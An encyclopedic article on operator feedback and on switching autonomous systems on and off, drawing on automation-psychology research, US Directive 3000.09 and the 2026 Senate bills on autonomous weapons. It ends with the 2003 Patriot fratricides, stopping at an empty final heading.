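# Operator feedback, activation and deactivation controls in autonomous systems

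## What the requirement asks for and why people need time to use it

Operator feedback, activation and deactivation controls let the person responsible for an autonomous system see what it is doing and switch its functions on and off. Safety rules in many fields require them, and a household example shows why. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has one button and one light, which stays green throughout. Pressing the button starts the cleaner and pressing it again pauses it, but after ten minutes it restarts by itself. Only holding the button for three seconds switches it off. Although the off switch works, an owner who pauses the cleaner because the cat has been sick on the carpet, and then goes to find a cloth, cannot tell from the light that it is about to restart and may not know how to switch it off.

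This requirement concerns the operator, the person responsible for a system while it runs, whether on site or remotely. The operator needs feedback on the system's status, a way to activate it deliberately, and a way to deactivate or override it. The United States directive on autonomous weapons, for example, calls for status feedback and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

Status feedback is what the system shows the operator about its mode, actions, limits and faults. A mode is a state that determines how the system responds to an input or event. For example, the same button may start a robot vacuum cleaner in one mode and pause it in another. Feedback protects against mode confusion, where the operator believes the system is in one mode while it is in another. The book chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* attributes the resulting errors to person and machine together,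 because they require both a user who has lost track of the mode and a device that responds differently to the same input in different modes. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper, traces mode problems to misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how the system behaves in it, and failing to predict what comes next. A label naming the mode may therefore not be enough to prevent errors, since an owner could know that the vacuum cleaner is paused and still not expect it to restart.

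Activation means deliberately switching a function on. It protects against use outside the conditions the function was designed for, because it gives someone a chance to check that those conditions hold. That chance is lost if the function starts by itself or at an accidental touch.

Deactivation protects against further harm once something has gone wrong. Override serves the same purpose more narrowly, giving the operator's action precedence over the system's without necessarily switching the system off. In either case, the system needs a safe state, which is the condition it enters when it stops or fails, chosen to limit harm. A vacuum cleaner can simply stand still, but an aircraft in the air can't, so someone or something must keep flying it.

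### The time budget

A control is worth something only if its effect arrives before the harm does. The time budget is the time between the first sign of a problem and the moment when intervention comes too late. Everything between the sign and the remedy has to fit inside it:

time to report + time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time to take effect < time to harm

In an example with invented numbers, a pump filling a rooftop water tank fails to shut off, and the water will flood the floor below 600 seconds after it passes the full mark. The sensor and alarm take 10 seconds to report the problem. The caretaker takes 60 seconds to notice the alarm, 90 to decide that it is genuine, and 40 to reach the switch. The pump then takes another 10 seconds to stop. The total is 210 seconds, so the tank does not overflow.

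The same pump could instead feed a sealed pipe that bursts four seconds after the pressure starts to climb. Even with the caretaker sitting at the switch, it might take half a second to report the rise, one and a half to notice the report, two to decide, one to act and one for the pump to stop. That adds up to six seconds, so the pump stops two seconds after the pipe bursts. The switch would still pass an inspection. A better alarm would not prevent the burst, because even an instant report leaves five and a half seconds of delay. A pressure valve or cut-out that acts without waiting for the caretaker would work, because it leaves only the half second to report and the second to stop.

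The water tank is also less safe than it looks. If the caretaker is out of earshot and notices the alarm after eight minutes instead of one, the total comes to 630 seconds and water spills onto the floor. An engineer can measure the delays of sensors and motors once and rely on them, but people's response times vary, so a design that works for a typical response can fail for a slow one.

### Why watching is hard

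*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that operators need more time to respond when a machine does most of the work. Its examples come mainly from process plants and partly from flight decks. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

The operator's ability to notice problems suffers first. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms therefore have to do the monitoring, and someone then has to notice when the alarm system fails. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so that the trend becomes visible only once it is past controlling. The delay in reporting the fault has then used up all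 the available time before the operator could respond. As a remedy, Bainbridge proposed that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

Operators also take longer to decide what to do when they take over suddenly from an automatic controller. Those who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over suddenly has no such preparation and must act on minimal information. They may also act clumsily because manual skills decay without use, just when the process probably needs unusual handling. Bainbridge considered manual shutdown usable when the process could be left for several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening. In Bainbridge's view, somewhat faster failures needed responses drilled on a simulator, and failures within a few seconds needed a reliable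 automatic response.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, examined how far trained people can fall short of this in practice. They put 20 airline pilots through a one-hour simulated flight on a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had flown the type in service and six were finishing their training on it. They designed the flight around situations likely to expose gaps in the pilots' understanding of the flight management system, the computer that can steer the aircraft along a programmed route.

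Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how to abort the take-off at 40 knots. At that speed the autothrottle, which sets engine power, will push the levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left that step out. Later, with the aircraft locked on to its landing approach, the researchers asked how to leave the approach mode, which a pilot might need to do to avoid another aircraft. Seven pilots knew no way to do it, and only three could name all three ways. In both cases, professional pilots failed at deactivation even though working controls were within reach.

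Feedback also worked poorly. When the researchers cut the radio signal that guides the descent, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the relevant instrument. The cue was that some markings disappeared from the display, and people are poor at noticing when something is missing. Pilots made activation errors too. Five of the six trainees and two of the 14 experienced pilots at least once entered a new target but forgot to engage a mode that would fly to it.

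The study had no comparison group in an older cockpit, the detection times were an observer's impressions, not measurements, and some of the answers were descriptions of what a pilot would do. It cannot be used to estimate how often such lapses happen on ordinary flights, but it does show that the gaps exist and that experienced crews may not know they have them (one remark from the debriefings was "I never knew that I did not know this").

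Sarter and Woods studied whether operators know the machine, while Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied how automation affects people's grasp of the task. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules, and then made the program fail. Participants with low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was happening and what would follow, took longer to decide after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on a problem to passively receiving an answer. Reviewing the result in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, Willems and Heiney (2002) note that when the program did less, people maintained better situation awareness and coped better by hand.

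That suggests giving the machine only some of the work. To see which part, Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, compared ten ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. In some runs the automation failed three times, for a minute each, and the student had to carry on by hand. Students eliminated the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out. They eliminated fewer when the computer also helped with the strategy. But they let the most boxes through under fully manual control, so involvement alone doesn't ensure that people catch everything.

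Single experiments of this kind often disagree, so Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 of them in a meta-analysis. They ranked the conditions within each experiment by how much the machine did, then correlated that rank with the results on a scale from −1 to +1. With more automation, routine performance improved (+0.51), but performance after the automation broke down (−0.34) and situation awareness (−0.29) got worse. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was much stronger (−0.90) in experiments that compared automation that only gathers and analyses information with automation that also selects the action. That figure comes from six experiments at most, and rank correlations don't measure how large an effect is in seconds or errors. Still, it fits Endsley and Kiris's proposal that people who no longer choose the action are poorly prepared to take over. It is also evidence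 against a middle level of automation that has all the benefits without the drawbacks.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results apply to complex workplaces at all. They argue that complex technological systems behave in emergent and essentially unpredictable ways, so experimental data are a weak basis for inferring how people will perform in them. This is a good reason not to estimate a takeover time for a power station from a game with coloured boxes. It is a weaker reason to doubt the direction of the effect, which Sarter and Woods also found among working pilots.

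Recent work leaves the question partly open. Johnson (2025), writing on industrial systems, still treats the trade-off as clear, but relies on the 2014 analysis rather than a new test. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), a meta-analysis of research on cars that steer and brake under a driver's supervision, describes the literature as mixed. Some studies find that drivers glance away from the road markedly more often when the automation is on. Some find mental workload suboptimal, while others find it much the same as in manual driving. Bainbridge's half-hour is therefore better read as a warning about monitoring when little happens than as a figure that holds for every task.

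### Trusting too much, and too little

Even an operator who is awake and watching may accept what an automated system says or does without checking it. This tendency is called automation bias, and it can harm the operator's decisions. A related problem is complacency, the unjustified assumption that all is well. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on complacency, describes experiments in which people could hand a simple sorting task to an automatic aid. Students used the aid no less after it had failed, and in a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using it throughout the period of failure. However, only 35 per cent of the students used the aid under normal conditions, and half did when the workload was high.

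Operators can also trust a system too little. Willems and Heiney had 16 air traffic controllers work simulated traffic, in some runs with a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft. The controllers trusted the tool least in the heaviest traffic, when they needed it most, although its algorithms had not changed. Feedback therefore has to let operators judge when to trust the system. That judgement is harder to practise when a system is reliable. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes a conundrum in which operators become less aware, and less likely to manage a takeover when one is needed, as a system becomes more reliable and robust.

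### Approval, supervision and neither

How much all this matters depends on what happens when the operator does nothing.

When an operator must approve each action, the system proposes the action and waits. A slow operator causes a delay, which is harmless unless the situation is getting worse in the meantime. This arrangement keeps some of the benefit of automation. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), 12 professional pilots flew a simulation in which a computer found and identified targets. In one condition the computer also released the weapon, and in another the pilot made that decision. In both conditions, the pilots were more accurate at tracking, a separate task they always did by hand, than when they also handled the targets themselves.

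An operator's approval may not be a meaningful check. Bainbridge pointed out that a person cannot check a computer's decisions in real time when the computer decides faster and uses more variables than the person can. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. If the proposals come quickly and are nearly always right, automation bias will lead the operator to approve them without checking, and the approval step will only add delay.

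In supervised autonomy, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, so the action goes ahead by default if the operator is slow to respond. The time budget matters most in this arrangement, which also depends most on the operator's vigilance. Kaber and Endsley distinguish monitoring, where a person waits for a critical event, from fuller supervision, which can include choosing plans, redirecting the system and taking back parts of the task. Fuller supervision gives the operator more to do, but they thought people were ill-suited to both roles.

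When an autonomous system runs without supervision, people must set all its limits before activation: where it may run, for how long, and what makes it stop by itself. The same applies to a supervised system for any hazard that develops faster than its operator can respond, though the operator may still be useful against slower ones. For fast hazards, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response "whatever the investment needed", and advised against building the process if no such response was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

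## The United States rule for autonomous weapons

The United States Department of Defense has had a written rule on autonomous weapons since November 2012. It reissued the rule in January 2023 as Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Both versions cover the design, testing and use of weapons, but exclude mines, unarmed platforms and cyberspace operations.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage (use force against) targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, which may be a single vehicle or a specific group, such as one particular formation of tanks. A missile that can attack only the column an operator has chosen is therefore semi-autonomous. A missile that can search for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model of tank does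 not count as a specific group. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and argues for updating the directive's definitions.

The distinction determines which weapons need approval from senior officials, but the operator's interface has to meet the same standard in both cases. It must be easy for trained operators to understand, give them "transparent feedback on system status", and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements are meant to let operators make informed and appropriate decisions about engaging targets.

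The standard is a trained operator, and the armed services must certify that training. Training guarantees less than it seems to, as Sarter and Woods found with airline pilots. The clause also sets no limit on the time between an operator's decision and the moment the weapon stops, so a weapon with clear procedures could comply and still stop too late to prevent the harm.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required "traceable" feedback, and the 2023 version changed that word to "transparent" but little else in this clause. The 2023 glossary does not define "transparent", so the difference rests on ordinary meaning. An investigator can follow traceable feedback back to the sensor reading behind it, which helps most after an accident. On that reading, transparent feedback is more useful to the operator because it shows what the weapon is doing now, while there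 may still be time to stop it. The 2023 text still covers tracing elsewhere, where it calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain.

In 2023 the department added an example to the clause that designers will probably find more useful. According to the example, an interface can be made understandable by showing which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform. A display reading "automatic" may leave an operator unsure whether the weapon will fire by itself or wait for permission, and showing who does what next would make this clear.

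### Limits that do not depend on the operator

Directive 3000.09 also covers cases where the operator is not watching or cannot respond in time. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to destroy missile launchers inside a ten-kilometre square and allows it 30 minutes. During that time, the drone operates under supervision and continues unless an operator intervenes. If it is still searching when the time runs out, it must break off the attack or get new instructions. The attack therefore ends if the operator does nothing, so the time limit doesn't depend on anyone reacting.

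The 2012 version mentioned only a time limit and required a weapon that could not meet it to "seek" operator input. The 2023 version adds geographic and other limits and replaces "seek" with "obtain". The newer wording gives better protection when an enemy is jamming the radio, because a weapon that has sent a request and received no reply has sought input but not obtained it.

This safeguard works only for limits that the weapon can measure. A drone can use a clock to detect that 30 minutes have passed and, if nobody is sending it a false signal, satellite positioning to detect that it has left its square, but neither helps it detect that it has mistaken a truck carrying food for a launcher.

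The 2012 text barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from starting to choose its own targets if it lost communications. The department dropped this protection in 2023 and relies on classification instead. A weapon with any mode meant to work autonomously no longer qualifies for the exemption from senior review that applies to semi-autonomous weapons, so officials may examine such a mode before anyone uses it.

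The 2023 directive also incorporates ethical principles for AI that the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020. The "governable" principle requires the department to design AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences. It also requires an ability to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. It does not specify whether a person or the system must have that ability, so an automatic cut-out of the kind Bainbridge wanted for the fastest hazards would arguably meet the requirement.

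### Testing and senior review

A software update may break a weapon's off switch. When engineers change a weapon's software, the directive requires tests to confirm that critical safety features still work and to identify any new "operating states". An operating state is a description of the system's status at a given moment, such as its mode. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees weapons testing for the department, can order separate tests of each new state. A change in how the weapon moves from one state to another may require new tests of the whole system. Such a change can lead to mode confusion, because operators trained on the old version may not expect the new transition.

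For weapons that use AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms with new data. This form of control works between missions, so it can keep a drone from repeating a mistake but cannot change an engagement already under way.

In 2012 the department required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons functioned as anticipated. Since 2023 it has required them to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will do so. The newer standard is more realistic, since no test programme covers every situation on a battlefield, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is enough.

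Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding (making the weapon available for operational use). The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary responsible for research at the first review and the under secretary responsible for acquisition at the second. At the first review, the officials check that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They have to verify the requirements for status feedback and deactivation only at the second review, when the weapon already exists and a poor interface costs more to fix.

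In urgent cases the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review. The 2012 waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, although a separate duty to conduct legal reviews remains. LawAI, a legal research group, lists an autonomous weapons waiver policy among the notable AI provisions of the defence act for fiscal year 2026.

### Attacks too fast for approval

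Some supervised weapons that defend against "time-critical or saturation attacks" are exempt from senior review. A time-critical attack leaves little time to respond, and a saturation attack involves more threats than the defenders can deal with one by one. The Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in the Iraq war of 2003 belong to this broad class.

An example with invented numbers shows why the department makes an exception. Eight missiles will hit a ship within 20 seconds, and an officer needs five seconds to approve each shot. The officer can approve only four shots in time, so the other four missiles hit the ship. Under supervised autonomy, the ship fires at all eight without waiting for approval. But if one of the eight targets is actually a friendly aircraft, and an interceptor takes six seconds to reach it, the officer has only six seconds to notice the error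 and destroy the interceptor in flight, so the officer's veto gives the aircraft's crew very little protection.

The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon has failed. This implies a time budget, but the definition includes no figure for how long intervention takes and no method for measuring it. A ship's defence system with a six-second veto might or might not qualify, depending on how its assessors count the time the officer takes to notice that a veto is needed.

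The exemption removes the review by three senior officials, who would otherwise have to confirm before fielding that the interface works. It removes this check in the cases where an operator has the least time and the quality of the display matters most. The duties on testing, limits, status feedback and deactivation remain. The exemption covers only materiel targets, meaning equipment and not people, and the department must document its decision that a weapon qualifies.

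In 2012 the exemption covered the defence of crewed bases and the onboard defence of crewed vehicles and ships. It now also covers networked defences, where the weapon may be some distance from the base it protects, and the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The need for speed is a weaker justification for the second addition, because waiting for approval would risk only equipment and not the lives of a crew. The danger to anyone the weapon hits by mistake is the same whether or not the vehicle or vessel has a crew.

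Switching off an autonomous weapon is not always safe. The directive counts the loss of an intended function as a failure, and states that reducing risk does not mean "never engaging targets". A deactivated air defence system will not shoot down friendly aircraft, but it leaves the people it protects exposed to attack. The safe state therefore depends on whether an attack is under way, and the operator may be unsure of that.

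### The proposals of 2026

In June 2026 President Donald Trump directed the military and national security agencies to speed up their adoption of AI, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. That summer, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) still treated the 2023 directive's review process as the existing one, and noted that "appropriate levels of human judgment" had lacked a clear definition.

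A department can rewrite its own directive, so several members of Congress tried to put the requirements into law. On 4 June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (S. 4682). On 8 June, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (S. 4707). The two bills treat the operator's controls differently from the directive and from each other.

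| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Coons-Reed bill | Kelly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status information | Transparent feedback on system status | No mention in the interface clause; operators must be able to detect unintended behaviour | Enough information on status and decision logic to understand and control the weapon |
| Switching off | Clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions | "Clear ability" to activate and deactivate, plus a means of human intervention | A way to intervene in or end the use of force, when appropriate given system design |
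| Supervised defences against fast attacks | Exempt from senior review only | Exempt from the main policy, operator duties and review | Allowed if human supervision remains part of the operational design |

Coons and Reed improve on the directive in two ways. They replace "clear procedures" with a "clear ability", which is closer to what an operator needs, and they settle the ambiguity in the "governable" principle by giving human operators the means to disengage or deactivate a system. Their interface clause, however, omits status feedback. An operator who must detect unintended behaviour will need some information about the weapon, but a designer could argue that less than full status feedback is enough.

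The bill's exemption for fast attacks is much broader than the directive's. It exempts supervised defences from the bill's general policy, its duties on human judgement and monitoring, and its requirement for a means of deactivation. The testing section applies only to systems under that policy, so its clause on activating and deactivating functions would not cover these defences either. Directive 3000.09 would still cover them, but if the department weakened the directive, the bill would not replace the lost requirements. Another exception would allow a weapon without continuous human monitoring if the Secretary of Defense found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee objected within 30 days.

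Kelly's bill deals more directly with the effects on operators. It would require them to take regular tests in identifying targets and assessing threats manually, which addresses the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. It would also let them report an inadequate interface without fear of reprisal. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to certify any weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision before the department fielded it. Certification would come only after a team playing the enemy had tried to jam the weapon's communications and feed it false signals.

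Both bills contributed to the Senate's annual defence bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), which has separate sections on acquiring autonomous weapons and on human oversight of the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Kelly had added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force. According to the Arms Control Association, most of the committee's language follows Coons and Reed's bill, with substantial parts of Kelly's. The committee wanted operators to be able to supervise a weapon, end its use of force, take manual control through a fail-safe and receive adequate monitoring data. Breaking Defense (2026) also listed a central repository for reporting incidents, which could eventually supply the missing record of how often operators intervene too late.

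Much of this would depend on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, and the Arms Control Association noted that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Handling more certifications with far fewer staff could lead to slower fielding or less thorough checks.

On 8 December 2026 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiated between the two chambers. The House version is titled *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Its early sections include standards for autonomous weapons that defend against small drones and requirements for the autonomy of uncrewed surface vessels. The June drafts contain senators' proposals, which the negotiators may have changed or dropped. No provision becomes law until both chambers pass the same text and it is enacted.

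### How much the qualifiers give away

Kelly's design requirements all apply "to the maximum extent practicable". Three of them, on supervision, intervention and manual control, also apply only "when appropriate given system design". The requirement to give operators information on status and decision logic does not have this second condition.

The two phrases set different tests. "Practicable" concerns what engineers can achieve, so a manufacturer that left out a workable stop command to save money would have difficulty showing that it had done everything practicable. "Appropriate given system design" takes the design as given. A manufacturer could therefore try to avoid a rule meant to shape the design by building a drone with no radio receiver and then arguing that a stop command is inappropriate for a drone that cannot receive one.

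Some such condition is reasonable. A torpedo deep underwater may be out of contact, and the last second of a missile's flight is too short for a person to intervene usefully. A radio link on every weapon would also give an enemy something to jam or take over. An unconditional duty could ban weapons that Congress wants to keep, or make some of them less safe. The bill could allow for these cases without accepting every design by requiring the manufacturer to show why the mission rules out a stop command and what limits replace it.

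The bill's certification requirement leaves the same gap. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to confirm that a weapon allows for "ultimate human responsibility", but the definition of that term includes the same phrase about system design. The status requirement is firmer, so if a weapon lacked the controls, an operator might be able to watch it make a mistake and understand why, but have no way to stop it.

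### Faster fielding and firmer control

In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a four-star command for autonomous warfare. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that the command is meant to address an acquisition system that is not keeping pace with technological change. Coons and Reed share some of that ambition, since their bill would make it policy to "maximize" the use of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, alongside "continuous and rigorous human oversight".

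Sponsors of a House bill object to any machine having the power to decide by itself to kill. The bill, announced by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) in *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons*, aims to prevent intentionally lethal strikes without meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker. The Center for American Progress also supports firmer control, but in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* it puts more weight on safety and existing legal duties, and wants the defence bill to hold the department to them.

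These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they often concern different kinds of speed. Hegseth objects to the months or years before a weapon enters service. A clear status display does not slow a weapon in combat, and designing one early need not delay the weapon much. Senior review and independent testing do take time, so the dispute there is whether they find enough faults to justify the wait, which neither side measures in its published case.

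Requiring a person to approve each strike slows the weapon itself. That delay is easier to accept for an attack on people that a commander has hours to plan than for the defence of a ship. The House sponsors limit their demand to intentionally lethal strikes, so it would not cover systems that shoot down missiles. It would also miss a battery that misidentifies a crewed aircraft as a missile and fires on it, because the strike on the crew would not be intentionally lethal. The sponsors also allow supervised autonomy, because they accept either "meaningful human oversight" or a human decision-maker. The value of the rule would therefore depend on whether the supervisor had time to act.

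### When the supplier can switch it off

The directive gives the controls to trained operators. A company that supplies the AI may also be able to disable it, especially if the software runs on the company's computers or depends on its updates. Whether the company is allowed to do so is a separate question from whether an operator can stop a weapon that has gone wrong.

Directive 3000.09 does not address a supplier's right to disable a system. It requires the department to protect weapons against tampering and interference by unauthorised parties, and its definition of failure includes enemy infiltration of the supply chain. A supplier acting under its contract is not obviously an unauthorised party, but the operator could still lose a function without warning, possibly during an attack, just as they could through unauthorised interference.

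A supplier can have good reasons to intervene, such as discovering a dangerous fault before the military does or learning that someone is using its product in a way the contract forbids. But it usually lacks the feedback it would need to shut a system down safely. An engineer at headquarters may know that a model is misidentifying vehicles but not that a convoy is relying on it at that moment. Warning the operators and letting them choose when to stop would deal with the fault at less risk. Refusing to renew a contract, with notice, raises fewer safety problems than cutting off a deployed system.

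Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) linked the Senate's proposed restrictions to the AI company Anthropic in its headline. The draft would prohibit using AI to launch nuclear weapons, to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgement, or to monitor and target individuals in the United States. Such limits would let Congress decide what the military may do, rather than suppliers through their terms of use. Suppliers would then have less reason to keep a switch for enforcing their own rules, though they might still want one for faults.

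The military can reduce its exposure whatever the contract allows. The Senate committee's bill has sections on competition in AI procurement and on adding alternative models to the department's generative AI platform, and having a second supplier makes losing the first less serious. Kelly's manual proficiency tests would also help, because their stated purpose is to keep operators able to carry out missions when autonomous systems are "unavailable or unreliable".

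## The Patriot missile system in the Iraq war of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed the three people aboard. In both cases the operators had controls that could have prevented the shot.

### How a battery fires and how its crew can stop it

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a van called the engagement control station, where the crew watch the radar display. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how an engagement unfolds. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of the system. The radar first detects an object, and the computer classifies it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The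 crew consider any information they have from other sources, apply the rules of engagement and decide whether to fire. If they fire, the interceptor missile steers itself to the target.

The computer classifies an object partly by how it flies and partly by whether it answers an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. Equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. An enemy missile does not reply, but neither does a friendly aircraft whose equipment has failed.

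In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, a form of supervised autonomy, it fires unless an operator halts it.

The crew can also abort a missile in flight, or keep the launchers on standby so that they cannot fire. A U.S. Army manual (2016) also describes a choice between automatic and manual identification. An operator must therefore know the engagement mode, identification mode and launcher state to predict what the battery will do next.

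According to Hawley, Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built in the 1970s to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where classification mistakes are much more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for semi-automatic operation. The Army was pleased with the results and began to rely on the mode. Hawley mainly criticizes it for being "mostly an all-or-none operating mode". Operators can stop an engagement but have few ways to influence how the computer reaches the decision to engage.

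### The Tornado, March 2003

Patriot's mission in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

Shortly before three in the morning local time on 23 March, a British Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry, reports that a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They sent an IFF challenge and received no reply. The track met all the criteria, so they fired. The interceptor killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

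The crew had few other ways to check the symbol. Their equipment for the encrypted form of IFF worked, but they had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought the Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, so those codes might not have helped. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the track as friendly.

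Accounts differ widely on how long the crew had to decide. The board put it at about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds but does not explain how the Army arrived at that figure. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, defending the crew, describes a track that seemed to be seconds from striking their radar. The figures may cover different parts of the engagement. A minute might have been enough to call the neighbouring battery, but ten seconds would hardly have been enough for the crew to discuss what they saw.

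The crew could have held fire. The board found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The board's summary describes the crew as launching the missile but does not name the engagement mode, so it is unclear whether they approved the launch or allowed an automatic one.

Waiting would have gone against the crew's training, which taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It would also have been risky, because a real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed the radar and killed people near it. The crew had no way to know that the computer's criteria were unusually loose. Engineers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

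Central Command, which ran the American side of the war, concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command's investigators found no negligence.

The Tornado's crew lacked feedback too. The navigator had checked that the IFF switches were set correctly, but some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. The crew could not use the procedure for flying home without IFF because they did not know that theirs had failed. The British review therefore recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure, and a live test with a ground station or other control authority after each take-off.

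### The F/A-18, April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left their batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. No missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready status, which in effect added an approval step. But if the computer was already tracking a target, the order to make a launcher ready was also an order to fire.

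On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 past Karbala, in central Iraq, on his way back to an aircraft carrier. A Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile, and the battalion's command centre designated it as one. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and judged that the missile was heading towards the battery. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command found that the matching reports made all three groups of operators "increasingly confident" that the threat was real.

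The second report was probably not independent confirmation. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce false ballistic missile tracks. Two batteries could therefore report the same false missile because their radars were interfering with each other. A display that showed why the reports probably agreed would have helped the command centre more than another missile symbol.

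The tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know the mode or forgot, under pressure, what a ready launcher would do in it. Either way, this was mode confusion, and a control meant as a safeguard caused the launch. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's seeker, which switches on near the end of the flight, detected White's aircraft.

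News reports of Central Command's findings differ on what the command centre ordered. According to The Washington Post, it ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* cites the summary as stating that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and that staff violated the proper procedures for doing so. NBC's wording fits Hawley's explanation better.

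The last control was to abort the interceptors in flight. White's father told reporters that White had reported seeing two launches by radio, and that the missiles destroyed his aircraft less than ten seconds later. In that time an operator would have had to realise that the launch was a mistake, doubt a track that two batteries had confirmed, and send the abort command. An Army board nevertheless found that there was enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley called the board's finding hindsight bias and doubted that the crew knew they had engaged an F/A-18. A Central Command spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

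### Why the veto went unused

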